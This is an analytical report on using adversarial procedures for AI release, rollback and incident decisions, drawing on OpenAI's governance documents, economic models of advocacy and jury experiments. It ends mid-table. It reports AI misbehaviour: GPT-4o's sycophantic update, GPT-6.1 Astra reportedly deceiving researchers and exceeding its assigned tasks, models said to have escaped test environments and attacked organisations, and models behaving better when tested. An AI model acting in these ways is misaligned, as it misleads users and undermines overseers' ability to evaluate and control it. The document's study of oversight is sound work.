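# Adversarial adjudication for release, rollback and incident decisions about AI systems

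## How release, rollback and incident decisions are made now

In adversarial adjudication, opposed parties each argue a side of a disputed question under fixed rules about evidence and proof, and someone who belongs to neither side decides. Courts in the United States and Britain work this way, as do some regulators when they hold formal hearings. AI companies mostly don't use this process. When a company decides whether to release a model, whether to pull one that customers already use, or what went wrong after an accident, its staff usually write up the evidence, a committee reads it and executives decide. Usually nobody is assigned to argue that the proposal is wrong.

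That has begun to change slightly. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines under which a colleague writes a report against the training team's safety argument before senior managers rule on it. Whether companies should adopt more courtroom practices depends partly on what they already do. OpenAI has published enough about its process for this section to use it as the example.

### Terms

In an *adversarial procedure*, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral decision-maker rules. For example, one team argues that a new coding model is ready for customers, another argues that it isn't, and a panel from outside both teams decides. In an *inquisitorial procedure*, the decision-maker or a neutral investigator gathers the evidence. In the same example, the panel itself would choose the tests for the coding model, have them run and question the engineers.

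The *adjudicator* is the person or panel that decides after hearing the parties, such as a board committee that has heard both teams on the coding model. An *advocate* is assigned to argue one side regardless of their own view, so an engineer who likes the coding model might still spend a week building the case against it.

The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. If the burden is on the developer and the tests can't show whether the model would help a novice break into a bank, the model stays unreleased. The *standard of proof* is how probable a claim must be before the adjudicator may act on it. A panel might want to be 99% sure that a model won't delete customers' files before releasing it, but only 30% sure that it does before pulling it. *Disclosure* is the duty to give the other side relevant evidence, including evidence that hurts your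 own case. The release team would have to give its opponents the 40 test runs in which the model misbehaved along with the 4,000 in which it didn't.

A release team would probably present its side as a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries. For the coding model, the team might argue that it is safe enough for employees to use because a monitor reads everything the model writes and caught 98% of planted attacks in testing. A critic could answer with a *defeater*, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. For example, the critic might argue that the planted attacks were easier to spot than real ones.

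### Time, reversibility and evidence

A *release decision* makes a model available, inside the company or to customers. The company usually has weeks to decide, and it picks the date. Waiting loses it money and market position, but these losses are rarely permanent. A release can be much harder to undo, depending on how the company does it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes many types and degrees of deployment, from access through the developer's own servers to publication of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer can switch off its servers but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Before release, the company has to predict from tests how the model will behave in use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it will at work (researchers call this evaluation awareness).

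A *rollback* withdraws or restricts a model already in use, or returns users to an earlier version. The time to decide shrinks to days or hours, because the model may be causing harm in the meantime. There is now evidence from real use, but it arrives as unsorted complaints, screenshots and monitoring alerts. A rollback is fairly easy to reverse. If the alarm turns out to be false, the company can restore the model, though with some disruption to customers who had built things on it. The risk of harm from waiting and the ease of reversal both favour acting before the case is fully argued. Courts and regulators do this through *interim suspension*, a temporary halt ordered before the full hearing.

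An *incident decision* is a finding about what went wrong and what must follow. It can take months, though the law may set a deadline for a first report. The evidence consists of logs, messages and the memories of the people involved, all of which can be lost. A company can revise a mistaken finding later, but only if somebody kept the records. Of the three decisions, this one looks most like an ordinary court case. The investigator's interests also matter most here, because the company that holds the logs is often the one that made the mistake.

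### Who decides at OpenAI

The basic document for releases is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. It covers a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, to hack, and to speed up AI research. The harms it addresses are thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Before a deployment that falls under the framework, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results in a "Capabilities Report" to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper research, such as trials by human experts. If a model has crossed the "High" threshold, staff also prepare a "Safeguards Report", which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well those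 protections work, and what risk remains.

The group then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or finds the protections inadequate and suggests conditions or fixes. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

This process loosely resembles inquisitorial procedure more than adversarial procedure. The advisory group asks questions and can order more evidence. But the people who gather the evidence work for the company whose product is under review, and the executives who decide aren't neutral about whether it ships. The group may choose to seek an outside expert's opinion. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material, and can report suspected violations. None of these people is assigned to argue against deployment, and the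 employees' right to raise concerns is a much weaker check than a duty to look for problems would be.

OpenAI has said little about the standard of proof. Its advisory group must be "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI attaches no probability to either phrase. It is more definite about the burden of proof. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how it meets Californian and European law, OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. Doubt about a model's abilities therefore counts against the model, at least in such cases. The same document commits OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and to name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. An opposing advocate could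 use those conditions to challenge a decision, but the process does not include one.

The board committee can slow a release, and has done so. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested a delay of models and had asked many other times for more information before its final review. The committee seems to rely on files that management has prepared, so it has to notice what they leave out.

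Incidents follow a separate process. Under the governance framework, OpenAI staff first judge whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. A response team then contains the damage and investigates the root cause, scope and impact. The company determines whether the law requires it to notify anyone, and may hold a retrospective "if needed". OpenAI therefore investigates its own incidents, and the procedure includes no representative of the people harmed.

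Some of this is changing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, in August 2026 OpenAI called its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. It isn't clear how much of the 2025 version this applies to. The newer documents deal mostly with model training, which the older process largely left out.

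### The September 2026 guidelines

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026. The paper proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and conceded that safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

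*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account by 卜, describes the steps for approving a training run. The training team writes a safety case explaining how it trains the model to behave, how it confines the model, and how it monitors it. Someone else then writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The managers responsible for the run also answer for the safety case and the handling of any incident in their performance reviews.

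Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easy to stop a run. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has an even chance of spotting a real flaw. The chance that at least one of them stops the flawed run is then 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. But vetoes also increase false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a sound run one time in ten, at least one of them will veto it 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

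It is doubtful, though, that the three vetoes are independent. All three managers read the same argument from the same team, so none of them will read about a problem the team overlooked. They may also share a boss. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI was merging its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president. If the head of safety reports to a research executive who holds another of the vetoes, those two will tend to decide the same way.

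The dissent report is the only step that could give the managers new information. Its author comes close to being an advocate, because the assignment is to find fault and the other side must reply. Yet the author works for the same company and, as the wording stands, could even be another member of the training team. The managers are not neutral adjudicators either, since one of them may run the department whose training run is under review. The guidelines do provide for auditors with enough access to check the safety case, and for the board committee to see it. They concern training, so a model that passed this review would still face the release process described above.

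Another of the rules requires no argument. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. This is a very pure form of interim suspension, because anyone who wants the run to continue has to act.

In November 2026 OpenAI extended the approach to a model's whole life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides that life into research, deployment inside the company and deployment outside it, with a review before each move to a wider stage. During research the models work in closed environments, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company had also just begun to let outside assessors work on its premises. Staged reviews have a clear advantage over a single launch decision because each stage produces evidence for the next. Their weakness is that many people have spent months on the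 model by the last review, which adds to the pressure to release it.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that no one knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects complicated arguments, unprincipled judgements and heavy commercial pressure, so that companies carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Adding an opponent to the procedure doesn't obviously meet this objection, because two sides can argue well about a claim for which there is no agreed test and still leave the judge guessing. But if the burden of proof lies on the developer, a judge who is left guessing should say no, and an opponent may help by exposing the guesswork. Much then depends on whether the judge is in a position to refuse.

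### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's post-mortem a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of everyone else. But *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* reports that some of the expert testers who talk to a model before launch said this one felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, so the testers had no numbers to support their impression. The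 company relied on the favorable test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Someone could have pointed out in advance that the good A/B test results that reassured OpenAI were weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic. In training this version, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that the changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like answers that agree with them, and an A/B test also measures, more or less, whether people like the answers. The test therefore shared a bias with the training that had caused the problem.

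By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday, three days after launch, it began returning users to the earlier version. The full rollback took about 24 hours, a figure that Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* also gives. OpenAI held no hearing, and it's hard to see how one would have improved on that speed. If this case supports adversarial procedure, it supports it for the decision to launch rather than the decision to roll back.

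The framework would probably not have helped either. OpenAI had published its revised version ten days earlier, but flattery is unrelated to the risks it covers, which are weapons, hacking and automated research. Under those rules, a change of tone in an existing model could reach hundreds of millions of people without review by the Safety Advisory Group.

There is a decent case that an advocate against the launch would have stopped it. People inside the company already had the objection, but no one was responsible for arguing it. An advocate would have had a reason to ask the uneasy testers what exactly felt off, to notice that no test covered it, and to make the argument about A/B tests above, which needs no new data.

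The argument that an advocate would not have helped is that they would have had no firmer evidence than the testers, whose concerns look stronger in hindsight. GPT-4o in ChatGPT had been through five major updates since its launch. If experts had found something slightly off in most of them, such a remark carried little information, and people would soon have stopped listening to an advocate who pressed every one. The post-mortem doesn't say how often testers had raised similar concerns about updates that turned out fine, which would be the most useful figure here.

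OpenAI instead committed to treating behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and to blocking on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. In courtroom terms, the company changed the burden of proof but kept the same parties. This may take less effort, but it still relies on someone being willing to say, close to a launch date, that a vague worry is serious enough to block the launch.

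### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite decision about its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, 2026, the day it published the training guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release it because internal tests had shown that the model did not meet safety standards, according to the AFP story *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises The Wall Street Journal's reporting that, in the tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

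This case shows that companies without an internal opponent don't always ship, since an ordinary internal process gave up a flagship product at considerable cost. It is harder to say how good the decision was. To assess the finding that the model "did not meet safety standards", an outsider would need to know what the standard was, how often the model fell short of it, how contrived the test situations were, and whether GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using, would have passed the same tests. Outsiders could not test any of this themselves because the public never had the model, whereas anyone with an account could check GPT-4o's misbehavior.

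All evidence about release decisions is lopsided in this way. A bad launch becomes public within days, but a mistaken cancellation leaves hardly any trace because nobody sees how the shelved model would have behaved. Anyone who judges a company's process by its visible errors will count only the bad launches and tend to conclude that more caution is always better. That may be true for models like these, but a count of public failures can't establish it.

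The two cases also call for different advocates. The April 2025 decision lacked an advocate against release, whereas the September 2026 decision to cancel would have needed one in favour. That advocate might have argued, for example, that the tests were unrepresentative or that a restricted release to a few customers would have been safe enough. An advocate whose only task is to oppose launches, like the author of OpenAI's dissent report, would have had nothing to add to a decision to cancel.

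Objections get lost at OpenAI when no one is obliged to answer them. Months before OpenAI models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations in 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that security was inadequate. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which carried an investigation by The New York Times. Such an email is like an advocate's brief without a hearing. A rule requiring the training team to respond to dissent, as in the September guidelines, would at least have forced a reasoned reply.

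A rule may not be enough. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He wrote that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

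In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, including a co-leader of its safety-case programme, told its oversight bodies that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, have an obvious interest in that account, and they acknowledge in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that other versions of events are circulating. If they are even partly right, assigning an employee to attack a safety case might protect that employee, who would only be doing the job. But the critic might instead learn to write the kind of dissent that a training team finds easy to answer.

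The GPT-4o launch and the Astra cancellation each happened once, under one procedure, so they cannot show whether anyone would have decided differently if someone had been assigned to argue the other side. That depends on how judges respond to argument.

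## Formal models of when opposed advocates help a judge

Since the 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of a judge who must rely on people with an interest in the outcome. In most of these models, a party can hide evidence but cannot fake it, and the judge knows what each party wants. Opposed advocates help the judge in some models, make no difference in others and occasionally do harm. The result depends on a few assumptions, and not all of them hold for AI.

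### What a judge can learn from silence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They assumed the evidence is verifiable, so a party can withhold a test result but not invent one.

Suppose a developer has measured how often its coding model deletes files by mistake, and everybody knows that it has. A developer with a rate of 1% will publish it, so a sceptical judge assumes that a silent developer has a rate above 1%. A developer with a rate of 2% should then publish as well, to avoid looking worse than it is, and so should one with 3%, 4% and so on. Only a developer with the worst possible rate has nothing to gain by publishing. The judge therefore learns the truth from one biased party, and an opponent would add nothing.

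To draw the right inference from a developer's silence, a judge must know which facts matter and what the developer wants. A naive judge infers nothing from silence and learns only what somebody shows them. An opponent is more useful to that judge, because a fact that hurts one side usually helps the other. Even so, Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge. It works best when the parties' interests are strongly opposed.

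The inference also fails if the developer might really have no result to show, because the judge cannot tell a developer that never ran the file-deletion test from one that ran it and hid the result. This is common with AI, where nobody can list in advance every test a careful company would have run.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 of 1,000 new AI models are unsafe. If a model is unsafe, its developer finds proof of this with probability 0.6 and may hide it. An opponent searches independently, finds proof with probability 0.5, and always presents it. Nobody can prove that a safe model is unsafe.

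When the developer is the only advocate, the judge hears nothing in any of the 1,000 cases. Developers have proof against 120 of the models, but because they are silent in every case, the judge learns nothing from their silence and the probability stays at 0.2.

An opponent exposes 100 of the 200 unsafe models and stays silent on the remaining 900 of the 1,000 models, 100 of which are unsafe. The probability that a model is unsafe, given the opponent's silence, is therefore (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.111.

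If disclosure is also compulsory, an unsafe model gets through only if both sides fail to find proof, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. When neither side presents proof, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.84, or 0.048.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models among the silent cases | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone, free to hide proof | 200 of 1,000 | 0.2 |
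| Opponent added | 100 of 900 | 0.111 |
| Compulsory disclosure, no opponent | 80 of 880 | 0.091 |
| Opponent and compulsory disclosure | 40 of 840 | 0.048 |

Disclosure alone works slightly better than an opponent alone because the developer is more likely than the opponent to find proof. Disclosure is probably also cheaper, if someone can enforce it.

A neutral investigator with the same 0.5 chance of finding proof would do exactly as well as the opponent. The result depends on whether someone finds the proof and shows it, not on their motive. So advocates are better only if they search harder than a neutral investigator or find evidence that one wouldn't.

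The example also assumes that the two searches are independent. An opponent helps most when it looks where the developer didn't. If it only rereads the developer's test files and finds what the developer found, it adds nothing to what compulsory disclosure already revealed, and the probability stays at 0.091.

People may also search less when they know that someone else is searching. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, found that this can happen even when two biased experts want opposite things. In the example with disclosure, adding an opponent would still help the judge unless it cut the developer's chance of finding proof from 0.6 to 0.2 or less (at 0.2, 200 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 80 unsafe models, the same as with disclosure alone). A fall that large seems unlikely.

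I would worry more about the disclosure rule, because it doesn't require a developer to hand over proof it never looked for. If the rule led the developer to stop testing, the judge would be back at 0.111 with an opponent and 0.2 without one, so the duty to disclose needs to be paired with a duty to test.

### Why one investigator stops early

The main argument about effort comes from *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates it with three possible decisions. For the coding model, these could be releasing it to everyone, shelving it, or the default of releasing it to a few customers. The company releases the model to everyone if it has only good news, shelves it if it has only bad news, and goes with the default if it has both or neither.

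Looking for either kind of news takes the same effort and has the same chance of success. The company can see the evidence but can't write an enforceable contract about its quality, so it ties pay to the final decision.

Suppose each search succeeds half the time, and a single investigator earns a bonus if the findings lead the company to depart from its default decision. Searching only for bad news earns the bonus 50% of the time. Searching for both good and bad news earns it only if exactly one search succeeds, which also happens 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). The second search doubles the work for no extra pay. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the default in place and earns no bonus, just like one who did nothing.

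If evidence is harder to find, a large enough bonus can get one person to search for both sides, but it is expensive. If each search has a 40% chance of success, the person earns the bonus 40% of the time with one search and 48% of the time with two (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 12.5 times the cost of a search. At that minimum, the company expects to pay six times the cost of a search (0.48 × 12.5) for two searches.

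Two advocates give the company the same evidence for a third of the money. Each wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so a bonus of about 4.2 times the cost of a search is enough, and the expected pay for both is twice the cost of one search.

The argument for advocates depends mainly on whether pay is tied only to the decision. A company that pays for each verified flaw, as many do for security bugs, can get one person to search in both directions by also paying for verified good news. Advocates may still have some advantage. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, extended the analysis to contracts that reward the information provided and found partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. But an advocate who finds evidence that helps the opposition has an incentive to hide it, and Beniers and colleagues assume that agents can't conceal anything.

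Their own contribution concerns timing. Suppose both sides search at once and the critic finds a serious flaw in the first week. The release team can no longer win a full release, so it will keep working only if the company also rewards the default. But the default is also the outcome when neither team searches, so the company would be rewarding idleness. If the critic starts after the release team has finished, the company can set the critic's reward based on what the team found. OpenAI's September guidelines follow this order, with the dissent report written against a finished safety case. Working in sequence delays the decision, or reduces the searching if the deadline is fixed.

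### Who should lose when nobody has proof

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found adversarial procedure strictly better than inquisitorial procedure, even when he assumed that the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Adversarial procedure does better because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one party and so learn something even when neither has conclusive evidence.

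As a simplified example, suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and that, unlike in the earlier example, evidence can prove either. The developer knows the truth 90% of the time and the opponent 30% of the time, and each reveals only what helps their side. If both are silent, the judge should rule against the developer, who would very probably have had proof if the model were safe. The judge is then wrong only when the model is safe and the developer doesn't know it, which is 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.1). A neutral investigator who knows the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two parties, must guess in the other 40% of cases and is wrong in half of them, so the error rate is 20%.

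If each party knew the truth 60% of the time, the adversarial error rate would also be 20% (0.5 × 0.4), and the advantage would vanish in this simple version. The advantage comes from one side knowing much more than the other. Shin (1996), in a working paper of the same title, described this as increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. The same is not true of the arbitrator's information. An AI developer that holds the logs and training records is the kind of party that should bear the burden of proof.

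However, the whole gain in this example comes from the burden of proof, not from the opponent. The judge is the sceptical one that Milgrom and Roberts described, and rules against a silent developer whether or not the opponent has proof.

It is also much harder to prove that an AI model is safe than that it isn't. One transcript can show that a model will help someone break into a bank, but no number of clean transcripts can show that it never will, especially if the model can tell when it is being tested. A judge who demands proof of safety will therefore never approve a release. If the judge accepts a good argument instead, someone has to check it for flaws, so an opponent is useful again.

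### Wasted effort and unequal resources

The economist Gordon Tullock thought that adversarial litigation was mostly waste. Zywicki explains in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* that the best legal procedure is the one with the lowest combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure. Tullock compared litigants to lobbyists, who spend money to win a favour rather than to inform anyone. Much of what one side spends only cancels what the other side spends.

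*Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) quantifies this with a model in which each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the developer spends *d* and the opponent spends *p*. The developer gets 100 × *d* / (*d* + *p*), so its marginal return on spending is 100 × *p* / (*d* + *p*)². The developer stops when that return equals 1, the cost of another unit. The two sides are alike, so *d* = *p*, the condition becomes 100 / (4*d*) = 1, and each side spends 25. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each gets half the prize, as they would have if each had spent 1.

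If the judge gives half the weight to a neutral investigation, the parties' spending falls from 50 to 25. Parisi concluded that the best procedure is usually a mixture. He also summarised the judge and economist Richard Posner's reply to Tullock. Posner argued that the parties should shape the case because they bear its costs and benefits.

I think the waste is a smaller problem for release decisions than for lawsuits, because a company can cap it by giving each side two weeks, a fixed computing budget and twenty pages. Parisi's model also leaves the truth out of the part of the contest that the parties fight over, so a side with no case does as well there as a side with a good one if it works as hard. That is too pessimistic when some of the evidence is a transcript that anyone can read.

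Unequal resources are a bigger problem. Suppose the opponent must spend four times as much as the developer on each unit of effort, because outsiders have to work through an ordinary user account while the developer's staff can inspect the model directly. In the same contest, both sides now spend 16, but the developer gets 80% of the prize and the opponent gets 20%, whoever is right. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, modelled adversaries who buy public evidence. They found that when evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and the other collects more.

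Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, conclude that a given level of justice always costs society less under adversarial procedure, but that the result can be very unequal because each side's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation. For AI, this means an outside opponent of a launch needs paid staff, computing time and access close to the developer's own. An employee assigned to oppose the launch can get these more easily, but depends on the company for a salary.

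### Costly, selective and false evidence

Advocates choose which evidence a judge sees. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compared a judge who sees the most favourable evidence from each side with one who sees the average of a sample. Suppose ten tests of a model give failure rates of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 13%. The developer presents the 1% and the opponent the 13%, so a judge who takes the midpoint arrives at 7%, although the average of all ten is 4%. Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither procedure is always better, because the parties know more than the neutral investigator. The 13% might be a fluke, or it might come from the one test that resembled real use, and an average would hide that. A judge who sees all ten results and hears both arguments avoids most of the problem.

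Preparing evidence also costs money, and it may expose trade secrets. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, found that an opponent can then make the judge worse off. Suppose a developer's evidence is only just good enough to be worth presenting. If the developer stays silent, the judge will think somewhat worse of the model than the developer does. But if an opponent will also give evidence, the developer expects that evidence, on average, to bring the judge closer to the developer's view. Silence then does less damage, so the developer stays silent to save the expense. The judge gains the opponent's evidence but loses some of the developer's, and the loss can outweigh the gain even when the parties want opposite things. Kartik, Lee and Suen present this as a qualification of Shin's argument. Emons and Fluet, in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*,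 similarly found that the judge may do better by barring one party from reporting.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. If the developer stays silent, the judge is left with too favorable a view. The developer expects the opponent's evidence to correct that view, so it gains less by hiding its own. An additional party then always helps the judge. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US road-safety regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. For AI companies, this suggests making concealment expensive before appointing opponents, or at least at the same time.

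The models discussed so far assume that the parties can't lie. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) drops that assumption. Two parties with opposed interests both know the truth, and either can misreport it, but a larger lie reduces the liar's payoff more. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, each side sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. A judge who gets conflicting recommendations knows that at least one side is exaggerating but can't always tell which, even though both sides are fully informed.

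Evidence about AI systems falls somewhere between verifiable proof and unsupported assertion. A panel can check a harmful transcript by running the same prompt on the same version of the model, though the output may vary from run to run. Claims that the prompt was unrealistic or that the testers didn't try hard enough are much harder to check. GPT-4o's testers were right to be uneasy, but their unease was far from proof. Giving the panel the raw logs and the means to rerun tests would make it harder for either side to exaggerate.

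### The price of delay

The calculations above ignored the time a hearing takes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 100, each week of hearing causes a loss of 1, and the judge releases any model unless someone presents proof against it. If the chance that a model is unsafe is 0.2, an opponent who catches half the unsafe models prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. The hearing is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than ten weeks.

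If the developer already has to disclose what it finds, the opponent catches 40 more unsafe models per 1,000 rather than 100. The saving drops to 0.04 × 100 = 4, so the hearing has to finish within four weeks. The disclosure rule by itself saves 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12, and handing over files takes much less time than a hearing. On these numbers, a company should start with disclosure.

The answer depends heavily on the loss assigned to an unsafe release. If it is 1,000 instead of 100, the opponent's contribution alone would justify nearly two years of hearings. An opponent can defend almost any delay by imagining a large enough catastrophe, while a developer who inflates the weekly loss from delay can dismiss almost any hearing. It would be sensible to settle both figures before either side knows which model they will apply to.

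Similar arithmetic can justify an interim suspension. If an unsafe model in use causes 10 units of harm a week, and the probability that this model is unsafe is 0.2, leaving it running during the hearing causes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected harm a week. If suspending it causes 1 unit of harm a week, the company should suspend it and then hold the hearing.

### A judge who can't follow the evidence

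All these calculations assume that the judge can recognise proof. That is reasonable when the dispute is over whether a signature was forged, but less so when one side claims that a model deceived its testers and the developer replies that the model misunderstood an instruction.

Suppose the judge accepts genuine proof only 60% of the time. The opponent's effective chance of exposing an unsafe model falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and if the judge remains unconvinced, the probability that the model is unsafe is 0.14 / 0.94, or 0.149 instead of 0.111. The saving falls from 10 to 6. Suppose also that confident but mistaken arguments lead the judge to block one safe model in ten, at a loss of 20 each time. This reduces the saving by another 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6, to 4.4, so the hearing now has to finish in 4.4 weeks.

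The developer's reply can move these numbers either way, since it might expose a mistaken argument or talk the judge out of a correct one. A more expert judge would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. A neutral technical adviser could help the judge. This would make the procedure somewhat more inquisitorial, but Parisi's analysis suggests that may not be a drawback. Some researchers hope that AI systems arguing against each other could break hard evidence into steps that a layperson can check. How often judges make each kind of mistake has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from mathematical models.

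## Experiments with people on adversary hearings and appointed critics

Psychologists began to measure how judges respond to opposed advocates in the early 1970s, mostly with students playing the judges and lawyers. Many of these experiments can't show which procedure finds the truth more often, because the invented cases had no right answer. Later researchers used maths problems, which made mistakes easy to count. Opposed advocates helped in some experiments, but in others they made little difference or did some harm. The effect depended largely on whether anyone could check what the advocates said.

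### First impressions

In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether hearing two sides protects a judge from prejudging a case. College students heard about a tavern brawl in which a man used force against someone who had attacked him, and they decided whether he had acted lawfully. The case consisted of 50 short facts, 25 in the man's favour and 25 against. Half the students first heard about similar cases in which the violence was usually unlawful, so they expected him to be guilty. In the adversary version, one person read out the prosecution's facts and another read the defence's, while in the other version one person read all 50.

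The students without this bias decided much the same way in both versions. The biased students found the man guilty more often when one person read everything. In a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book on these experiments, Diamond and Zeisel suggested that people discount what an advocate tells them because they expect a slant. They may listen less critically to someone who seems neutral.

In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), the legal scholar Damaska objected that the researchers had "promised one thing and delivered another". The students received the facts as settled, so nobody presented or tested evidence. They also sat passively in both versions, although inquisitorial procedure depends on the judge asking the questions. In his view, the researchers had compared one closing speech with two. And since the case had no correct verdict, the biased students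 who convicted might have been right.

The result is still useful for a panel that has approved five models in a row and expects the sixth to be fine. Having two people summarise the evidence, one for each side, takes very little effort. But the benefit may be limited to close cases, and Damaska thought it might disappear even in this close case if the students had applied the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

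### How hard advocates search

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers rather than the judge. They had 104 first-year law students investigate a similar brawl by buying facts with points, which the students believed would count towards their pay. Each fact cost more than the one before. Half the students represented a client and expected to earn more if the client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The researchers also set the share of the evidence that favoured each student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

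Advocates with only 25% of the facts on their side bought 26 facts on average, while neutral students in the same position bought about 20. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the difference was not statistically significant, though advocates with 75% of the facts on their side bought about 18 and neutral students 23. Giving students a side therefore made them search more when most of the facts were against them, but it didn't increase searching overall, since both groups averaged about 22 facts across all conditions.

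The neutral students' effort fits poorly with Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that a single investigator will stop early, but that argument assumes that pay depends on the decision, and these students' pay did not. Students may also be more conscientious in a short experiment than employees are over months.

The advocates passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, while the neutral students passed on a fair sample of what they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what each pair would pass on to a judge.

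| Who investigates | Balance of facts found | Balance the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral investigators | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral investigators | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
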